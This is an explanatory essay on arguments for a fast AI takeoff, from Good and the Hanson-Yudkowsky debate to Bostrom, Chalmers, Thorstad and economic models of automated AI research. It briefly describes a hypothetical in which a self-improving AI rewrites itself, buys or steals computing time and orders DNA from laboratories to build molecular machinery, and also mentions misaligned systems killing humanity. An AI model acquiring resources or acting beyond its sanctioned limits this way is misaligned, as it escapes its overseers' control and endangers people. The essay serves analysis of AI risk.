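# The case for a sudden leap to superintelligence: LessWrong's arguments since 2010 and how they have held up

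## What the claim says and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. People who expect one disagree about how it will arrive. Takeoff is their word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers around the internet forum LessWrong, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that AI will pass from human level to superintelligence within hours or months, with little sign of it beforehand, and that the aims of the first such system will settle what happens to humanity. They worry most about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

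The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the economy first, so people can test them and bring governments on board. But the outcome then depends on many companies and states, and nobody really controls it, so there is reason to work on steering them. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, but whoever builds the first system has complete control over how the process goes. Researchers must have the theory of alignment ready before they can try it on that system, so there is reason to work on getting the technical details right in advance.

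### Takeoff, compute and scaling laws

LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. The forum's nickname for a hard takeoff is "FOOM". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three categories in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's takeoff ends when a system is vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined.

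These definitions are based on how long a takeoff lasts. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves an economy growing at more than six times its present rate and about to grow much faster.

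The terms "slow" and "fast" can mislead anyone reading the older and newer arguments side by side. When the economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual change in 2008, he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors improving many technologies over decades. Christiano's slow takeoff may be over in a few years. Yudkowsky's range in 2008, by Alexander's account, ran from a few hours to a few years depending on where one started counting, so a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense and a "fast" one in Yudkowsky's could take the same amount of time. The two men disagree about the state of the world beforehand. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed it already, and he has pointed out that this brings large effects sooner, not later. Hanson also thought machine intelligence could eventually bring the doubling time of world output down to months, but he disputed the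 idea that one project would leave everybody else behind.

Compute is the computing power that engineers use to train, test or run an AI system. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the compute used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error measures how badly it predicts. Within the range that researchers have measured, the error falls fairly regularly as they multiply the compute, so a company can estimate how well a larger model will predict before paying to train it. The law alone does not show how low the error must be before a model can write a working program or design a weapon, and much of the dispute about sudden jumps is over how lower error translates into such abilities.

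### The people and organisations

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009. According to EA Forum's *LessWrong*, he seeded it with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with him and Hanson as its main authors. LessWrong describes itself as a community for "refining the art of human rationality", and AI was one subject among several. Activity dwindled after about 2013 and recovered when a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017.

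The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Yudkowsky works. By MIRI's account, he founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years he concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Its leaders became pessimistic around 2020. They now say that the default outcome is human extinction and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

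Hanson, of George Mason University, was Yudkowsky's first sustained opponent. In late 2008 the two argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly and whether a small team could use such an AI to overtake the rest of the world. According to LessWrong, they debated again in June 2011 before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains most of what they said. It runs to more than 700 pages and includes guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky.

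Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying. According to Alexander, Christiano took over the gradualist side, reviving some of Hanson's points and adding his own. Even so, Christiano told Alexander that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. By November 2026 he sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, according to Mother Jones.

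Bostrom brought the subject to general readers with *Superintelligence*. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from that book and means a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, later became his co-author. Yudkowsky's fullest short statement of why he expects disaster is *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons posted on LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

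### From Good to the present

The core of the argument goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could do the same in turn, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's passage and tries to work out what sort of evidence would show how fast such a process runs.

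Good was hopeful. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In its early years, MIRI also wanted such a machine built soon. The conviction that the first one will probably kill everyone came later, and it rests on claims about alignment that Good's short argument doesn't include.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good describes the "intelligence explosion" |
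| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the institute that is now MIRI |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2011 | The two debate in person at Jane Street Capital |
| 2013 | The institute takes the name MIRI and publishes the debate as a book |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output |
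| 2021 | Yudkowsky argues with Christiano and others in conversations that MIRI publishes |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky posts "AGI Ruin" on LessWrong |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

### Five claims under one name

The full case for fast takeoff, including what Yudkowsky says about alignment, contains at least five claims, and each could be true while others are false. People on both sides have tended to accept or reject the case as a whole, and the definitions encourage this by combining separate properties. LessWrong describes a hard takeoff as an increase in ability that has three such properties: it is fast, abrupt and local. Christiano contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, which ties suddenness to the number of people involved.

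1. Self-improvement feeds on itself. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, and when it is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, it is an intelligence explosion. The claim fails if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, or if research has to wait for something that clever software cannot hurry, such as new chips. A stronger version, the software-only intelligence explosion, has better algorithms driving the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

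2. Progress comes in a sudden jump, or discontinuity: an advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, arriving at once. If ability climbs steeply but along a curve that an observer could have extended from earlier points, this claim is false, however dramatic the climb.

3. One project gets far ahead. In a local takeoff a single company, laboratory or government leaves the rest of the world behind, possibly by enough to hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The claim is false if competitors stay close enough to check the leader.

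4. Alignment must work on the first critical try. Engineers ordinarily learn from their failures. Yudkowsky holds that the first misaligned system capable of killing everybody will do so, which leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. He does not deny that researchers can learn from weaker systems. The question is whether what they learn still applies to a system strong enough to be dangerous. Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities generalise widely and its alignment does not. If the serious faults show up earlier in a form people can survive, and the repairs carry over, the claim loses most of its force.

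5. Someone must then use the first powerful AI decisively. Yudkowsky expects other builders to reach a dangerous level soon after the first, so a single well-behaved system does not make the world safe. Its owners would have to perform a pivotal act, an action made possible by that AI which permanently prevents others from building a catastrophic one. If laws, treaties or ordinary defences could hold the other builders back, nobody would need to.

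Some of these claims are forecasts about AI development: whether self-improvement accelerates, whether ability jumps and how far one project leads. In principle, measurements can provide evidence about them while development is still going on. The claim about the first critical try concerns engineering under unusual conditions, and its most direct test is the event that everybody wants to avoid. The pivotal act is advice about strategy.

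These ideas are also partly independent of one another. A first critical try does not require a sudden jump, because even if capabilities grow smoothly, some system must be the first that could kill everyone if it tried. A pivotal act needs at least a short lead, because otherwise rivals would reach the same level before the leading project had time to act.

A hypothetical example shows how self-improvement can accelerate without a jump or a runaway leader. Five companies each release a new model every twelve months, and each model improves on the previous one by the same amount. Then the models begin to help with the research, and the next five take ten, eight, six, five and four months. Counting the last model that took twelve months, each company makes six improvements in 45 months, where the old pace would have given fewer than four. The feedback loop is real and getting stronger, but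 no single step adds more than one year of progress at the old rate, so there is no discontinuity. If the companies also use similar tools, hire from one another and copy what works, the slowest may never fall more than one model behind.

Some serious forecasts predict a takeoff that is continuous but fast. Tom Davidson, whose work Alexander reviews in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, modelled the transition from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

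Critics say the LessWrong arguments have aged poorly because they led people to expect a small team with a decisive insight and a leap that outsiders would not see coming. Deep learning, the method behind today's systems, instead advanced through visible and very expensive scaling, with many competitors close together. This criticism applies mainly to the sudden jump and the single leader. Evidence from late 2026 has reopened the question of self-improvement. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent research group METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were progressing at nearly twice the earlier rate and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI research released the same month found a much smaller effect on a similar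 measure, Mother Jones reported.

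## The argument from machines that improve themselves

People suggested that AI could speed up AI research long before anyone tried to measure the effect. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can, but that ability alone is not enough. Each new machine may be only slightly better than the last, or take far longer to build, so progress can level off even if every machine improves on its predecessor. Later writers mostly accepted that machines could build better machines in this way, and argued about how large each improvement would be and how long it would take.

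### How much better is each generation?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out so that a critic can see which premise to reject. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

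1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and he considers both timescales cautious. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to end the research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

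Chalmers supports the first premise partly by appealing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to do it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how the AI is built. A more accurate copy of a human brain is no cleverer than the brain itself, so brain copying alone would not lead from AI to AI+. Machine learning could, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

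The third premise is Good's loop, to which Chalmers adds an assumption that Good left unstated. He calls it the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In another example, which Chalmers gives himself, the gain shrinks from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they increase intelligence by only about 21%. Both series fit Good's description of machines designing better machines.

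The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers also concedes that the result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm, so he limits the argument to measures that roughly fit people's intuitions about intelligence.

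Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting more intelligent. Yudkowsky described a speed explosion in a 1996 article now labeled "obsolete". He argued that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, then once machines do the work, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, with infinitely many in four years. Hanson saw little value in what Chalmers's analysis added, because he thought the main prediction follows from extrapolating historical trends. If Hanson is right, a person can expect growth to speed up a great deal without accepting the proportionality thesis.

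### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about investment. He asks what an AI gains by spending its intelligence on better algorithms, more computing power or faster computers, and whether it can reinvest the gains. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it produces fewer. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

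The time each round of self-improvement takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to start by improving its own code and renting computers, and to build new chip factories later. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. With constant reinvestment, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

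He sketches three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last, and millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually raises growth across the whole economy and no single system matters much. In an "explosion", the first system that can keep improving itself rewrites its software, acquires far more hardware and soon develops technology that people do not have.

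Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines apply to the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low. Bostrom argued, among other reasons, that engineers could run the system on more hardware or train it on a whole library, and that a single software insight might be all that is missing.

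If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which produces a steeper curve. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### A toy equation

One line of mathematics covers most of these cases:

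dI/dt = I^k

Here I is intelligence, t is time in years, and k measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up its own growth. (Yudkowsky's k, his neutron figure, is a different quantity.) If I = 1 at the start, intelligence initially grows at one unit a year whatever k is, and the curves for different values of k separate afterwards.

| k | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
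|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | diverges |

With k = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. With k = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With k = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months, the second five and the third three and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying at some point, when a physical limit takes over. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance corresponds to k = 2.

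The dispute about self-improvement is about the value of k, which the toy equation does not determine. Choosing 1.5, which gives an explosion, or 0.5, which does not, assumes the answer in advance. A short run of data would not settle the matter either, because after six months the three curves differ by less than 15%, well within the error of any existing measure of intelligence.

The problem of scale also applies here. If an observer records the logarithm of I, the curve for k = 1 becomes a straight line, as the curve for k = 0 is on the original scale. The curve for k = 1.5 diverges after two years on either scale. But k could change over time, staying above 1 for a few doublings and then dropping.

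### What Yudkowsky's evidence can settle

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. On the dates he uses, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had been many times harder to evolve than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and now use about a fifth of the body's energy. If cleverer brain designs had brought sharply diminishing returns, he argues, brains would have shrunk, keeping the same ability while using less energy. Because brains grew, he infers that better designs made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

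To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky "folds in" the curve. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate, but a self-improving AI supplies the effort itself, and more of it as it improves. Suppose intelligence grows as E^p, where E is the total effort so far, and a mind of intelligence I supplies effort at a rate I. Then k in the toy equation is 2 − 1/p. This makes k equal to 1 if intelligence rises linearly with effort (p = 1), 1.5 if it rises with the square of effort, and 0.5 if it rises with the two-thirds power. Yudkowsky thinks the hominid record looks linear or moderately steeper, which would put k at 1 or a little higher.

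This inference is weak because hominid intelligence has no unit of measurement, and the evidence from skulls, campfires and stone tools is too coarse to show whether it grew along a straight line or as a two-thirds power. Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger as hominids relied more on their wits to compete. Each million years may therefore have involved more selection pressure than the million before, which would mean the returns on that pressure were lower than the dates suggest.

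Yudkowsky raises this problem himself and answers it with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population. One with a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If the benefit of each mutation had become very small, hardly any would have spread. This argument sets a minimum for the benefit in surviving offspring, but an AI's self-improvement depends on the gain in intelligence. He concedes that the two can differ, for example where everybody prefers the cleverest available mate and a slight edge in intelligence brings a large reproductive advantage. The record does count against models in which every further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, but it still leaves a wide range for k.

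The history of science is harder still to interpret. Yudkowsky believes that adding scientists brings surprisingly little extra progress. He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. One explanation is that problems get harder about as fast as fields add people, in which case machines would face the same difficulty and k would be low. He favours another explanation, that people combine their efforts badly because they communicate through speech, need many years of schooling and cannot copy a skill from one head to another.

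Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 participants, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky suggests the team would have done better if it could have copied skill among its members. In a footnote he adds that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example substantially.

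He also points out that although farming, science and computers made humanity far more productive, people could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. World output still grew roughly exponentially. An AI could also improve its equivalent of the brain, so he expects its growth to be steeper than humanity's. This is a good reason to think that k is higher for an AI than for people, but it doesn't show that k is above 1. Part of humanity's growth came from a rising population, and without that, k for people could be so far below 1 that even a much higher k for an AI would still be below 1. Yudkowsky describes his model's predictions as vague and qualitative, and says he lacked the data to make numerical ones.

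### Tools that improve tools

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that loops of this kind are nothing new. He imagined a company called UberTool asking an investor to fund a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company would keep improving them in secret until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that occasional bursts of especially fast improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

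Hanson's real-life case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought nobody had come closer to the UberTool plan, and the group had a long head start on the century's most powerful invention. It still didn't become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

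Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak in Engelbart's case. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers with parts of their work, but it didn't change their brains, which did the designing. An AI that improves its own design changes the part that does the designing. Hanson answered that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AIs than for human teams with tools. The difference Yudkowsky identified is real, but how much it matters depends on how much of the work the AI does, because whatever people still do by hand will slow the loop, as it did in Engelbart's laboratory.

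Hanson also argued that ability comes more from accumulated content than from architecture. If a capable AI consists mostly of a huge number of separate things it has learned, a better basic design would help only modestly, and learning those things would still take a long time. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee's brain has nearly the same gross anatomy as a human's, but no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. He concluded that a moderate difference in design can have enormous effects.

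He acknowledges a gap in this answer, which is that humans also have language, so each generation can start from what earlier ones learned. Crossing the threshold to language may have been a one-time gain that better designs will not repeat. He suggests that humans may be only "1% over the threshold", since they can't transfer whole skills directly as AIs could. But he also notes that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit, in which case Hanson's objection still stands.

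### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a related objection in his November 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain works as part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment limits what people achieve at present, and most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilisation. A better brain alone would therefore change less than Good supposed.

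Some of the essay's supporting arguments are weak. It uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no method can beat brute-force search on random problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is trivial and useless for finding the limits of AI. Chollet also argued that exceptionally intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly exceptional things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. He did grant that the essay contained some valuable criticisms.

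Chollet later put his best point more simply in an interview on the AI Podcast (*François Chollet*). He accepts that self-improvement is real and can accelerate problem-solving, but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky responded nine days after the essay's date, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Many of the points in dispute were already familiar. Chalmers had shown in 2010 that the argument does not require general intelligence. It works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, so long as the abilities people care about rise along with it. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2013 that a very fast thinker would spend time waiting for the physical world. He compared it to a high-speed civilisation in a box with a slow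 internet connection, and expected it to work first on getting faster instruments.

These replies weaken the claim that an explosion is impossible. They do less to weaken the bottleneck argument, which is that k may be above 1 for a while but will then fall. The two sides then disagree about how much an AI improves before k falls.

### How long fast growth can last

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that AI may approach the human level, but he denies that growth can keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. As a warning, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model fitted an accelerating curve that would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

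He gives five reasons for doubt. Among them, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. Physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, rule out some ways to improve. One slow component can also hold back a whole process. If engineers cut nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time to almost nothing but could not speed up the rest, the algorithm would run at most ten times faster.

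His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced, at best, linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds that Chalmers and Bostrom offer very little support for their assumptions. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with one example: the small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing important. The example comes from the start of computing, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines. To support falling recalcitrance,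 Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, and supposes that the research effort behind it was roughly constant. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the effort behind each doubling had risen eighteenfold.

Defenders of the loop can answer parts of this. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and which of the two counts as "intelligence" is a matter of choice. Chalmers's argument also doesn't need growth to continue forever. It works even if the thesis holds for only one class of systems and a limited number of steps, provided those steps are enough to reach superintelligence.

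Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if improving a mind suddenly became much harder just past the human level, since he knows of no reason why that point should be special. He may be right, but improvement could still get gradually harder from there, as Thorstad argues.

Thorstad's case against the published arguments is strong, because neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides evidence that k stays above 1 through many doublings. But his objections apply mainly to growth over several orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and even his nine-tenths example allows a tenfold improvement. A loop that made AI research ten times faster for a few years and then stalled would be consistent with nearly everything in his paper.

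### From source code to laboratory staff

The older writers pictured an AI that redesigns itself. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government produces such an AI, which rewrites its software and buys or steals computing time. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machinery. Getting from the first sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take years or seconds. Yudkowsky also allowed for other beginnings, such as somebody with money running algorithms that scale tolerably well on an unprecedented amount of computing power, which is closer to how AI has developed.

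In today's version of the argument, AI systems work as research staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI that can accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Present systems write programs in the same languages as human programmers and with many of the same tools. Little of such a system's intelligence is in source code that it could rewrite, because most of its abilities lie in billions of numbers adjusted during training. When it finds an improvement to the training method, the benefit usually goes to the next model, after a new training run.

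Good's reasoning applies to either mechanism, since it requires only that one machine help design a better one. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the methods that engineers could extend. But the two mechanisms differ in how long each round of improvement takes. In the Chicago reactor, a small share of delayed neutrons lengthened the doubling time from a tenth of a second to two minutes, and a training run that takes months similarly delays the next round of improvement.

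Yudkowsky expected a self-improving mind without outside help either to get stuck or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between. An AI that does part of the research while people do the rest has a lot of outside help, so it can speed up progress for years without getting stuck or breaking through. The research also requires chips, both to test ideas and to train the next model, so in this version k depends on how much faster research goes when the researchers become cleverer or more numerous and the supply of computing power does not grow with them.

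## Diminishing returns and the need for computing power

Economists faced a version of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. The number of researchers kept rising while economic growth stayed roughly steady, and in 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation that could explain why. Many recent models of self-improving AI start from his equation. It improves on the toy equation by splitting the exponent k into two quantities that people can try to estimate from past research.

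### The research equation

Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^l

Here A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. R is research effort, the work that people and AI systems put into better algorithms. b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, the same effort produces the same percentage improvement each year, and if b is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better. l measures the returns to parallel effort. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If l is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work.

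While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, then when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. With b = 0.5, harder ideas cut the growth rate by 29%, and with l = 0.6, the doubled workforce raises it by 52%. The net effect is 7% faster growth, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. With l = 0.4 and the same b, the doubled workforce raises the growth rate by only 32%, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last.

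Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the ratio r = l/b. It accelerates if r is above 1, which is also when k in the toy equation is above 1. The acceleration can be mild. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years with l = 0.6 and about fourteen with l = 0.4.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so it can be measured. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, based on estimates from past research, doubling the effort on algorithms with the same number of chips would quite likely at least double the algorithms' quality, though r could be below 1.

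Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not settle the question. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* summarises their work, and Thorstad used the figure against Bostrom. But in forty years of Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles twenty times, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second puts r for chips at nearly 5.

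A value of r below 1 would rule out acceleration that sustains itself, but it would still leave room for a few years of very fast progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human one, since AI systems already work about ten times as fast and need no nights or weekends off. If automation multiplied R by fifty all at once and l were 0.4, progress would run about 4.8 times as fast as before. It would then slow by 7% with each doubling of A, taking more than twenty doublings to return to its old pace. If efficiency had been tripling every year, the next ten doublings would take under two years instead of more than six.

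The number of chips still matters when r is above 1. A group with one-hundredth of a large company's chips can run one-hundredth as many AI researchers. With l = 0.6 and equally good software, it would progress at about one-sixteenth of the company's pace. The equation allows an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but a small stock makes it slow. This counts against the older scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself on modest hardware.

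Some researchers doubt that adding AI workers helps much. In his October 2026 post *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. That would mean a low l, and probably an r below 1. He admits that the experiments are few. They also test copies of one model working together, whereas in the full loop the AI researchers themselves get better.

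### Partly automated research

R grows in step with A only if AI does all the research. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth keeps accelerating only if machines take over invention completely. If people must still do some of it, and that part is important enough, growth settles at a steady rate.

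*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better software adds to research before automation is complete. Better software lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and it lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. The distinction matters because a developer could make its AI a thousand times cheaper to run and still have to wait for its human staff to decide which experiments are worth doing.

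Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, is the source of the estimate that AI would take three years to go from automating 20% of human work to automating all of it. He considered only cognitive tasks, and counted a task as automated only if companies could profitably hand it to AI within about a year and there was enough compute to replace everyone doing it. He didn't expect cost to be an obstacle, because renting enough chips to match a common estimate of the brain's computing power already cost about $10 an hour.

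The model combines automation with rising investment in AI, so companies keep buying chips throughout the three years. Davidson also distinguishes what AI can do from its effect on the economy. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same.

Davidson was unsure how abrupt the economic change would be. Christiano had guessed that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and he put the chance of one taking less than an eighth as long at over 20%. His report is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since gathered much better data on several of its inputs.

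In March 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth examined software progress alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concluded from past algorithmic progress that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the whole process of AI research, from choosing a question to testing the answer. The systems of early 2025 struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

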